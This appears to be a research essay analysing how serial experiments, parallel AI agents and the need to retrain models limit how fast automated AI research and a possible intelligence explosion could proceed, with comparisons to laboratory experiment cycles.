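| Model design and optimizers | Which option learns more from the same computing | The advantage may grow, shrink or reverse at larger sizes |
| Training settings | Good values and how they change with size | Small errors in the trend add up |
| Training data | What a small model can learn from it | Loss is no longer a fair comparison, and a larger model may learn more |
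| Alignment training | Whether a method works on several different tests | The method may depend on quirks of the small model |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Whether the training software works | A small model may never succeed, which leaves it little to learn from |
| Reliability on a large cluster | Very little | Many faults arise only when thousands of chips work together |

Some large runs can be short. To check whether new code makes each training step faster, an engineer can run a few hundred steps at full size and stop. But a run that short can't show whether a model becomes unstable after six weeks of training.

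The pace of research depends heavily on the share of questions that need a long run. Suppose each step depends on the last, and a small test takes three hours while a large one takes three weeks. If every step needs a large test, 100 steps take almost six years. If half of them do, the chain takes about half as long. If one in ten does, the chain runs 9.5 times faster than if every step did, and if one in a hundred does, 63 times faster. This is Amdahl's law again, with the large tests as the part that can't speed up.

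None of these studies measured that share at a frontier company. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Researchers can do much of the fixing on small models or from a checkpoint. But if Anthropic is right that problems show up when something is scaled up, researchers will often have to wait for a large run to find out what to work on next.

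## Can many experiments at once replace experiments in sequence?

Running many experiments at once can replace running them in sequence if researchers can list the options beforehand and no result would change the list, but it works poorly when each result suggests what to try next. Tests of AI agents in 2026 fall between these extremes. In two tests, eight or ten agents achieved in hours what took a single agent a day or more. In a third, going from 50 independent agents to 100 added little.

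### Sweeps and sequences

A team that wants to compare 20 published optimizers can test all 20 at once and pick the best. Testing them one at a time would take 20 times as long and give the same answer.

Choi and colleagues give a formula for a similar case. A team can list K different research directions, G of them are good enough, and a failure gives no clue about which of the others will succeed. The team will find a good direction with probability at least 1 − δ if it tries

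(K / G) × ln(1 / δ)

of them. If one direction in 20 is good enough, 14 attempts give an even chance of success and 60 give a 95% chance. The team can make all the attempts at once. Going one at a time would only save it some computing, because it could stop at the first success.

More often, a result narrows down what to try next. Suppose a team has 1,024 candidate learning rates, knows that the lowest one works, and wants to find the highest one at which a model trains stably. Every value up to the limit works and every value above it fails, so one test in the middle rules out half of the values. If the team runs m evenly spaced tests at once, it cuts the range to 1/(m + 1) of its former size.

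| Tests at once | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

Cutting the number of rounds from ten to two takes about six times as many tests, which a company in a hurry might gladly pay for. Going from two rounds to one multiplies the number of tests by another 16.

Replacing sequential experiments with parallel ones takes many more runs when decisions depend on one another. Suppose a design involves six decisions with ten options each, and the best option for each decision depends on the earlier choices. A team that makes the decisions in order needs six rounds of ten runs. To finish in one round, it would have to try all one million combinations. If the decisions were independent, 60 runs in a single round would be enough, because the team could test each option separately and combine the best ones.

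Sometimes the useful experiments can't be listed at the start because they depend on earlier results. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, had agents improve a small language model within a fixed training time. In the seventh trial, an agent found that a central calculation was running slowly and fixed it. This freed up training time, which later agents used to train on much more data. The largest single gain came in trial 20, and the model's benchmark score eventually rose by 38.7%. A sweep planned on the first day probably wouldn't have included those later runs, because without the fix the extra data wouldn't have fitted into the time allowed.

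### How few rounds can be enough

Mathematicians study this trade-off as the batched bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a researcher repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs and tries to lose as little as possible by choosing inferior ones. In the batched version, the researcher has to choose a whole round of trials before seeing any of its results.

Suppose there are two options, a million trials, and payoffs that vary by about one unit from trial to trial. After n trials, a researcher can detect a difference in average payoff of about 1/√n. In the worst case, even a researcher who sees every result immediately will lose about √1,000,000 = 1,000 units compared with always choosing the better option. A researcher who sees results only at the end of each of a few rounds can keep the loss close to that by making each round longer than the last.

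| Round | Trials completed by its end | Largest difference that might remain undetected at its start | Most the round can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 31,600 | 0.032 | 970 |
| 3 | 178,000 | 0.0056 | 820 |
| 4 | 422,000 | 0.0024 | 580 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.0015 | 890 |

The later rounds can be very large because, if the researcher still can't tell the options apart, choosing the wrong one does little harm. With five rounds, the loss is at most about four times the loss from a million separate decisions, ignoring some constants. The number of rounds needed grows with log log T, where T is the number of trials, so a trillion trials would take only about one round more than a million.

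This result is encouraging for anyone who wants to speed up comparisons, but the researcher knew both options from the start. The theory doesn't cover how many rounds it takes to come up with them.

### A toy model of rounds and trials

A simple model shows what extra trials are worth when progress does depend on a sequence. Each trial produces a random gain from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The team keeps the best trial in each round and builds on it in the next, so the gains from successive rounds add up. After R rounds of N trials, the expected progress is

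R × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws. For large N it is roughly √(2 ln N), as noted by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, who use the same mathematics to compare ways of organising agents. The approximation runs somewhat high, so the table uses exact values.

| Trials per round | Expected best gain | Progress after 30 rounds | Rounds needed for 46 units |
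|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 46 | 30 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 97 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 146 | 10 |

Thirty rounds of ten trials yield about 46 units of progress, while the same 300 trials in a single round yield about 2.9. With 1,000 trials per round, 30 rounds yield about 97 units, so a hundredfold increase in trials only doubles the progress. If each round takes three weeks, the company reaches 46 units in 45 weeks with 1,000 trials per round, instead of 90 weeks with ten.

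The main reason to doubt these numbers is that they assume the team keeps only the best trial in each round. If the gains from different improvements added up, the team could keep all of them. Each trial would then add 0.4 units on average, and 1,000 trials would produce 100 times the gain of ten.

Some evidence suggests that small improvements combine. Karpathy applied all 20 of his agent's changes to a larger model at once, although the agent had found them one after another. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes agents that formed three teams to improve the same kind of small model, one on its architecture, one on the optimizer and one on the training schedule. The teams ran five-minute tests at the same time, and the seven improvements they found came from quite different parts of the training program.

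Assuming a normal distribution also matters, because it makes very large gains extremely rare. If a gain twice as large were a quarter as likely, running 100 times as many trials would raise the expected best gain about tenfold. A company therefore has more reason to run huge sweeps if it thinks a few ideas are worth far more than the rest.

Other omissions make parallel trials look too good. Agents running the same model tend to have similar ideas. If the gains within a round have a correlation of 0.75, picking the best is worth half as much as it would be with independent gains. Measurement error also reduces the value, because the apparent winner of 1,000 trials is often just lucky. If the errors vary as much as the true gains, the winner's true gain is on average 71% of the figure in the table.

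The model also leaves out what the team learns. Failed trials can improve the next round's ideas, which favours running experiments in sequence. But gains tend to shrink as a project goes on, as they did for Safdar and Saadeldin's agent, so the thirtieth round is probably worth much less than the first.

### Why throughput is not progress

Ning and colleagues compared one agent with ten. Their main task was Parameter Golf, an OpenAI challenge to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, with ten minutes of training on eight H100s. A single agent completed 2.26 trials an hour. Ten specialists, each responsible for one aspect of the training program, completed 18.15, which is eight times as many, or about 80% of the ideal tenfold increase. The shortfall came from the agents sharing chips, a job queue and a record of results.

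The specialists finished their first 200 trials in about 11 hours, while the single agent needed 88. Over those trials, the specialists reduced the model's loss by 0.73%, compared with 0.52% for the single agent. The single agent could learn from each result before starting the next trial, while ten agents working in parallel complete only about 20 rounds in 200 trials. Having fewer rounds did not visibly hurt the results on this task, but each arrangement ran only once, so the difference in scores could partly be chance.

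The next 700 trials produced only about a tenth of the improvement, bringing the total reduction to 0.81% after 900 trials. The starting point was already the best public solution, which probably left few large gains to find.

Agents can also complete many trials without learning from one another. When Ning and colleagues hid the record of earlier trials from the specialist agents, showing them only the current best solution and its score, 200 trials reduced the loss by just 0.33%. The agents found three improvements instead of 16, and none in the last 125 trials. They exceeded the evaluation time limit in 61.5% of trials, compared with 19.0% when they could see which earlier trials had exceeded it.

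Ten agents with identical instructions were nearly as fast as the specialists, at 16.79 trials an hour, but they repeated themselves more. By a measure based on the wording of their proposals, their 200 trials contained the equivalent of about 41 different ideas, compared with about 135 for the specialists and 62 for the single agent. The identical agents still reduced the loss by 0.60%, so repetition hurt their results less than one might expect from the count of ideas.

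### More agents or more time

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 30 past data-science contests from the website Kaggle and scored them by the share of human entrants they beat. Eight agents, each with its own chip, scored 59.9 after three hours. One agent using the same total chip time scored 56.8 after 24 hours. The difference in scores is within the margin of error, but the eight agents took an eighth of the time.

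Much of the improvement here too came from sharing solutions. In the full system, each agent starts from one or two of the best solutions so far, regardless of which agent produced them. When eight agents always started from scratch, they improved quickly and then levelled off after about nine hours. At 72 hours they scored 65.2, hardly better than one agent building on its own earlier work (63.5) and well below eight agents that shared solutions (76.0).

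The system also relied on fair scoring. Without a fixed, hidden test, eight agents scored 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72, because lucky results and faulty checks misdirected the search. A laboratory that runs more trials at once has more chances to be misled in this way.

Doubling from four agents to eight had little effect in the longer runs. At 24 hours the scores were 71.2 and 71.8, and at 72 hours they were 76.5 and 76.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to results for one, two, four and eight agents:

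score = 100 × g / (g + 1)

g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here N is the number of agents and t is the time in hours, and base-10 logarithms reproduce the measured scores. By this formula, it would take about 230 agents to achieve in three hours what eight agents achieve in 24, which is 29 times as many agents for a result eight times sooner. That extrapolates far beyond the eight agents tested, but it gives an idea of how quickly the number of agents needed might grow as the time is cut.

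Physical experiments can benefit from the same arrangement. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tests its own idea on its own robot and can copy or merge whatever works for the others. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly shortened the time needed to find a reliable way to train the robots.

A longer sequence of experiments is useful only if the agent keeps learning from it, and many agents stop learning. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, gave one agent and four parallel agents the same dollar budget. The four agents did better on three tasks but tied with the single agent on training a small language model. Both arrangements slowed down well before the money ran out. On a programming contest task, the single agent began with edits of around 100 lines and was soon changing only a few lines at a time.

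The remedy was to wipe the agents' memory periodically. Four agents that could see one another's solutions discarded everything except the best solution, then started again from there. They did best on all four tasks, and 32 of 36 restarts led to a new record in the following round. Ning and colleagues' agents also began each session with a clean memory, but they received a short summary of earlier results, and they did worse without a record of past trials. The summary let them avoid old mistakes without carrying a long history of their own reasoning. A useful sequence of experiments probably needs both a record and regular fresh starts.

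### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which better AI builds still better AI at an ever-faster pace, usually assume that more researchers always help by the same proportion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a standard equation of this type:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and the other letters are constants. The constant β reflects how much harder ideas become to find, and λ reflects how well research divides among people. If λ is 0.5, each hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times faster, with no upper limit. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also includes a constant penalty for parallel work.

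In the toy model, λ would fall as the number of trials per round grew, from about 0.21 between ten and 100 trials to 0.11 between 100 and 1,000, and 0.06 between 1,000 and a million. A forecaster who measured λ among small teams and applied that value to a million automated researchers would be far too optimistic.

Trammell makes a more general version of this objection. He argues that there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at any given time. The ceiling is set by what he calls "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing research, carrying it out, coordinating it and combining the results. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would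 have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise the ceiling by letting them test many changes at once.

He names two bottlenecks in AI research, the number of experiments that must run one after another and the coordination of researchers. A million automated researchers would have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and agree on what to do with them. He also argues that a company could not skip the sequence by trying everything at once. A model with 10 trillion parameters has at least 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device large enough to store them all.

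What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result in Trammell's model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | The usual forecast of an explosion still holds |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster without continuing to accelerate |

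Trammell doesn't claim to know which case holds. He thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them, so we can learn little about the ceiling from past growth.

He also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could become more intelligent and choose better experiments. They presumably won't leave to found competing companies. Copies of a model currently share the same biases, and he says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But developers could eventually make a group of AI researchers think more differently from one another than a human team does.

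Coordination may be the easier bottleneck to relieve. Trammell expects a large one-time gain when AI replaces human researchers, because copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Ning and colleagues have already tripled the variety of their agents' ideas, mostly through the simple step of giving each agent a different area to work on. Future systems might pass their internal states to one another directly instead of writing messages. None of this would shorten a training run, so the need to run experiments in sequence could become the main limit even if coordination improved greatly.

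Others had noticed parts of the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests in a note that a growing population of AI researchers might do the most divisible tasks first, leaving those that are harder to share. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* warns that applying the standard model far outside past experience is probably misleading, partly because research is hard to parallelize. Trammell adds that it may be possible to raise the limit, and asks how fast it could be raised.

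### Testing the limit with growing populations of agents

Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the declining value of extra researchers from the growing difficulty of the problem over time, two effects that historical data mix together. The experiment would show how many agents can work on the problem before they start to duplicate work or get in one another's way, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

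His formal paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the speedrun's past records to see whether the improvements work separately. If they do, different people could have found them at the same time. If many of them help only in combination with earlier ones, the contest probably had to proceed in sequence.

Wang and colleagues have come close to running the first experiment. They ran up to 100 agents for 12 hours on each of 12 tasks, including machine learning, formal mathematics and writing faster chip code. When the agents worked independently and only the best result counted, 50 agents achieved 81% to 100% of the gain from 100, about what the toy model would predict for a single round.

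Splitting the 100 agents into ten teams, each with its own shared forum, gave a better result on 10 of the 12 tasks. Making a team larger helped only up to a point. On all four tasks with larger teams, the average score fell when a team grew from 64 agents to 100, and on two of them a team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 independent agents. Ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The forum's index showed members of the largest teams only the newest and unread posts, which may have contributed to the decline. If so, the problem was in the parallelization technology, and a better forum might fix it. On the three tasks for which Wang and colleagues report results with a manager, the managed agents did worse than agents working alone, because they had to wait for the manager and couldn't share findings directly.

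Running an agent for longer sometimes helped even less than adding agents. On a data classification task, a single agent averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours, at the same cost as the 12-hour run, scored about five points higher. The agents ran on a 27-billion-parameter model, and agents on stronger models may make better use of extra time.

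In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues from the evidence so far that adding agents mainly solves problems faster and does much less to solve harder ones. He expects even billions of copies of today's models to struggle to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing the work, though he admits that the data are thin. In his introduction, he mentions a possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which many people attribute to a large swarm of agents. But mathematics may suit swarms unusually well, because agents looking for a proof don't have to wait for training runs.

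The experiments with agents varied how many agents worked together and for how long, but not how long each agent waited for a result. Researchers could test the effect of serial depth more directly by adding an artificial delay to every experiment and measuring how many extra agents it takes to make up for the delay.

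## What happens if every new generation has to be retrained?

Having to train a new model for every generation would probably delay a runaway acceleration in AI research, but it wouldn't stop one from starting. The research group Forethought roughly estimates the delay at 20% to more than threefold, depending mainly on how long training runs take when full automation arrives. Companies can avoid some of the waiting by improving a model several times between pretraining runs, though they probably can't do this for many generations in a row.

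Suppose automated researchers discover a better way to pretrain models. They can use it in their next experiment, but they don't become better researchers until the company has trained a new model with it. If that takes three months, and each generation has to be finished before the next can be started, the company gets at most four new generations a year, however fast the researchers work.

Some discoveries help sooner. Faster training code shortens the next experiment, and a more efficient way of running the current model lets the company run more copies of it. But neither makes each copy a more capable researcher. The objection therefore applies mostly to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In the simplest of these forecasts, every improvement in software immediately makes the AI researchers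 better.

### Forethought's two-step estimate

Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) is the main attempt to quantify the delay. Forethought published it as a rough research note and warned that it was less confident in the note's methods and conclusions.

The estimate starts from how many times software has to double in quality before the pace of software progress doubles. The median guess is five, though it could be as low as two or higher than ten. Retraining adds a second step to each generation, because the company first improves its software and then trains a model with it. To double the overall pace, the company has to halve the time each step takes.

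Five doublings of software halve the time for the first step, and the company needs a sixth to halve the time for the second, retraining. It would normally use a doubling of training efficiency to train a more capable model with the same amount of computing. Here it trains an equally capable model with half the computing, which takes half as long. The pace of progress then doubles after every six doublings of software instead of every five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling of software would be enough to double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two doublings.

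The effect on the total time follows from a geometric series. If the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before, and an endless series of them takes

T / (1 − 2^(−1/N))

where T is the time for the first. With N = 5 the total is 7.7T, and with N = 6 it is 9.2T, or 19% more. Going from N = 1 to N = 2 raises it from 2T to 3.4T, which is 71% more. Retraining therefore matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be fastest.

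The estimate assumes that software improvement and retraining happen one after the other, although a company can keep improving its software while a model trains. It also assumes that retraining is the shorter step. In early 2025, a leading model took about three months to train, and Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years.

### The simulation

Forethought also built two simple spreadsheet models, which gave much longer delays. Both begin when a company has just used 10^29 FLOP over 100 days to train a model that can do all of its AI research. In one, the company then spends half of that computing power on research and half on training the model further. In the other, every improvement in software makes the researchers better immediately. In the main case, both start at a speed that would double software in about 35 days if the researchers got no better, which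 is very roughly ten times as fast as in 2025.

The models run until AI capabilities reach infinity. Nobody expects that to happen, but the date is a convenient way to compare them.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, first run took 100 days | Retraining, first run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
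| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take three to three and a half times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless runs have already shortened to about a month when it begins, or companies find large improvements that don't need retraining.

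For the second row of the table, the retraining model amounts to roughly two equations. Let R be all the research done so far and E all the effective training the model has had, both set to 1 at the start, with time in days:

dR/dt = E / 60

dE/dt = 0.005 × R^1.5

In the first equation, research accumulates in proportion to the researchers' productivity, which rises in step with their training. In the second, 0.005 is one half divided by 100, because the company uses half its computing for training and the first run took 100 days. As research improves the algorithms, each day of training has a larger effect.

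Most of the delay comes from the start of this process. A day of extra training adds little to a model that has already had 100 days of it, so the researchers improve slowly until the algorithms are several times better. Their productivity reaches 1.6 times its original level after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 and 13 times after 200. (Forethought's text gives a hundredfold increase by day 200, which doesn't match its own table.)

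### Why the two estimates disagree

The two-step estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times as fast as today, whereas the simulation assumes that full automation arrives while runs still take 100 days. Retraining would therefore cause a longer delay if automation came suddenly.

If software progress sped up tenfold, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month, as calculated earlier. A company that saw this coming would have a reason to shorten its runs in advance, so the 30-day column is a more natural starting point for it. The 100-day column fits a company that was surprised by its first fully capable AI researcher.

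Both estimates assume that the company can spread training over enough chips. Halving the computing five times would then cut a 100-day run to about three days, and halving it ten times would cut it to just over two hours. Pretraining might get down to days, but reinforcement learning on tasks that take hours couldn't get close to two hours. Forethought accepts that retraining could slow an explosion much more if training can't be divided well enough among chips.

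Using efficiency gains to shorten training runs also assumes that the gains hold when runs use less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain comes from a few innovations that help more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If so, a company that halved its computing would lose part of the gain, and the sixth doubling wouldn't quite halve the training time.

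The simulation also assumes that the model is never replaced, although the note's title mentions retraining from scratch. The model trains continuously, keeps everything it has learned and puts each improvement to work at once. Suppose the company instead does 100 days of research and then trains a new model from scratch for 100 days on half its computing power. By the equations above, the first 100 days multiply total research by 2.67 and make the algorithms 2.67^1.5 = 4.4 times as efficient. The new run uses half as much raw computing as the original, so on day 200 the researchers become 2.2 times as productive, compared with 13 times under continuous training. Starting the run earlier or later hardly changes the 2.2 figure.

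Ege Erdil, who worked with Schneider-Joseph on the limits on splitting up training, made a version of the model in which each generation does start from scratch. Forethought links to it but doesn't report its results. Real companies are probably somewhere between the two versions, because they can keep training an old model with better data and methods but usually have to start again when they change the architecture.

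### A minimum time per generation

In both of Forethought's models, the delays between improvements can keep shrinking. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University examines what happens if they can't. He calls the time taken by one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time".

He proves that in a model with separate generations, capability can reach infinity by a finite date only if it grows without limit and the generation times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2, so infinitely many generations fit into two units of time. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many generations can't fit into any finite time. Larger gains per generation can't make up for this, so a fixed minimum generation time rules out a singularity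 however large the gains are.

The table shows how many generations a company could complete if the first took three months.

| Time per generation | Completed after 24 months | Completed after 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Always three months | 8 | 10 |
| 10% less each time, but at least one month | 14 | 20 |
| 10% less each time, with no minimum | 15 | no limit |

The one-month minimum makes almost no difference for the first two years, so an observer who saw generations getting steadily shorter couldn't tell from the record whether they would keep doing so. Ord similarly points out that measurements of research returns cover only a limited period, so they can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next.

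Ord expects generation times to stop shrinking well before they reach zero. If each generation then improves AI by a fixed proportion, progress settles into steady exponential growth at a higher rate than before. That rate could still be extreme, since one-month generations that each doubled capability would multiply it by 4,096 in a year. Ord also warns that research at a constant ten times its human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year, which would be dangerous even without further acceleration. He suggests governments might require leading companies to report their generation times for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

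Ord's result is compatible with Forethought's estimates because it limits how long acceleration can last, while the estimates concern how quickly it gets going. How low the minimum is depends on how much of an AI's improvement has to come from pretraining. Ord notes that some feedback loops, such as designing better pretraining, take months, while others, such as improving the software around a model, take seconds.

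### Better tools and more copies

That software, called scaffolding, gives a model its tools, instructions and memory. Changing it requires no training. In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimated that some improvements made after training raised performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, such a gain equals one and a half to almost three years of algorithmic progress. But a company can get that gain only once from each technique.

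More recent evidence suggests that strong models gain less from elaborate scaffolding. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared ways of running the same model on machine learning contests, with the same chip and 24 hours each time. Letting the model read files and run code directly, instead of only writing text for other software to run, made by far the biggest difference. Nothing added beyond that improved the results significantly.

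On one set of contests, a plain agent working in one long session beat an average of 66.5% of human entrants. When it was encouraged to delegate work, it beat 63.6%. Three copies of the agent beat 67.8%, but three copies that could message one another beat only 58.9%. The plain agent also matched or beat four specialised systems with every leading model tested, and fell slightly behind only with a much smaller model.

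Brilliantov and colleagues think that training models to work as coding agents has replaced much of what scaffolding used to do. If so, scaffolding gave researchers an early version of an ability that later models learned in training. The three copies in their test shared one graphics chip, whereas Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave each of eight agents its own, so the test doesn't rule out gains from teams of agents with more hardware. But it supports Ord's view that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold would soon run out of improvements.

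When inference, or running a trained model, takes less computing, a company can run more copies on the same chips. The price of inference at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Developers achieve some of these savings without training, for example by storing a model's numbers less precisely. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. This requires a training run, but a much smaller one than the larger model needed.

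More copies can't fully replace better ones, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can't yet do. If AI can do a share α of them, unlimited copies raise research capacity to at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone. The constant σ measures how easily one kind of work substitutes for another, and Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. The limit is then about 6 times when AI can do half the tasks, 62 times at 80% and 370 times at 90%. Raising it further takes a more capable AI.

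Capability gains alone aren't enough either, because they spread the same chips over more tasks. Tadepalli finds that an explosion needs both kinds of progress to be fast enough, which happened in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out limits on training compute and on experiments, so it doesn't cover the delay from retraining. But it does show why a company couldn't avoid that delay for long by running more and more copies of the same AI system.

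### Further training of the same model

Training an existing model further is slower than changing its scaffold, but it can add new skills and knowledge. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares it to Formula 1 racing, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving the aerodynamics. The best teams gain more during a season than from one chassis to the next. In one of the blog's examples, the average test score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 in its second version, with most of its pretraining unchanged.

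For example, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026 (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and Grok 4.6 five weeks later. Both belong to the same family of 1.5-trillion-parameter models. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) describes longer training of the earlier model as one of the main improvements in Grok 4.6.

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a model that its predecessor helped to train, and reports no new pretraining run. The company extended the supplemental training that follows pretraining, using an improved optimizer and a mixture of engineering data and AI-written text. It then had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples used for fine-tuning, removed faulty ones with automatic checks, and finished with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks.

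| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index of nine benchmarks | 56 | 61 |
| Long software tasks (DeepSWE) | 54% | 65.9% |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 15.7% | 26% |
| Very long engineering projects (SWE-Marathon) | 29.4% | 31.9% |

The gains were large but uneven. They were smallest on the very long projects, which may resemble AI research most closely. The work probably took longer than the five weeks between releases. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining data and June for the latest supplemental data, so some preparation may have begun before Grok 4.5 came out. Even so, the base model, which Musk said finished its first training only in May, had supported two releases by mid-August.

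OpenAI appears to have gone much longer without new full-scale pretraining. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, so GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 presumably improved mostly through other methods. But OpenAI may have changed the older base models substantially without fully retraining them, and it hasn't said how much each kind of training contributed.

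Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the choice to limited training compute, which companies put into expanding post-training for reasoning because it brought huge returns. Epoch AI expected this rapid growth to last not much more than a year, because each expansion adds more to the total as post-training's share of the budget rises. Tripling post-training raises total compute by only 10% when it takes 5% of the budget, but doubles the total when it takes half. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need far more training compute than GPT-5, and OpenAI's return to a new base model in 2026 fits this forecast.

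### How much depends on pretraining

Pretraining seems to determine how well a model can perform after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best scores that models can reach after post-training and finds that they rise consistently with pretraining compute, whereas the scores of models straight out of pretraining often don't. Post-training adds a lot to a model's scores, though how much depends on the task.

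*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of post-training can produce an ability the model didn't acquire in pretraining. If so, a company that stopped pretraining would eventually exhaust what its base model could do. The evidence comes largely from fine-tuning on small sets of examples, such as an earlier finding that 1,000 are enough to make a model answer as users prefer. Training on so few examples probably does bring out existing abilities more than it creates new ones. The claim is much less certain for reinforcement learning that uses as much computing as pretraining, or for months of training on new text. But post-training on that scale differs little from pretraining, so skipping pretraining would save little time.

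Extra chips also do less to shorten training when effort moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning on long tasks. A company that improves the same base model every month gets new AI researchers sooner than one that pretrains each time. But as those AI researchers take on longer projects, training them on such projects may become the slower step, and the minimum time per generation could then rise as AI improves.

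## How do AI experiments compare with laboratory experiments?

AI and laboratory experiments both take anywhere from minutes to months, except for the longest studies of animals and patients, which can take longer. So far, robots have increased the number of laboratory experiments in each round more than they have shortened the rounds, which often last far longer than the chemistry or biology requires. The clearest advantage of AI research is that its own progress can shorten its experiments.

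### How long a laboratory round takes

Biologists call their research cycle "design-build-test". They design a change to a gene or a cell, make it, measure its effect and use the result to choose the next change.

Some of the fastest experimental rounds avoid living cells. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremer and Romero, 2024) describes SAMPLE, a robotic system that makes and measures a new protein in nine hours. The system takes about an hour to join pieces of DNA into a gene, an hour to copy the gene, three hours to make the protein and three to measure how well it withstands heat. It makes the protein in a "cell-free" mixture, a bacterial extract that can still build proteins without intact cells. When the researchers checked the best designs in living bacteria, growing the cultures took two nights.

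Making a solid material takes longer because the ingredients have to react in a furnace. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes A-Lab GPSS, a set of robots in a nitrogen-filled box at Berkeley that makes air-sensitive materials. For each sample, the robots spend 19 minutes dispensing powders, 20 minutes mixing them and 37 minutes grinding the product and preparing it for X-rays. Heating takes 21 hours on average, or 94% of the total. People then help with the measurements.

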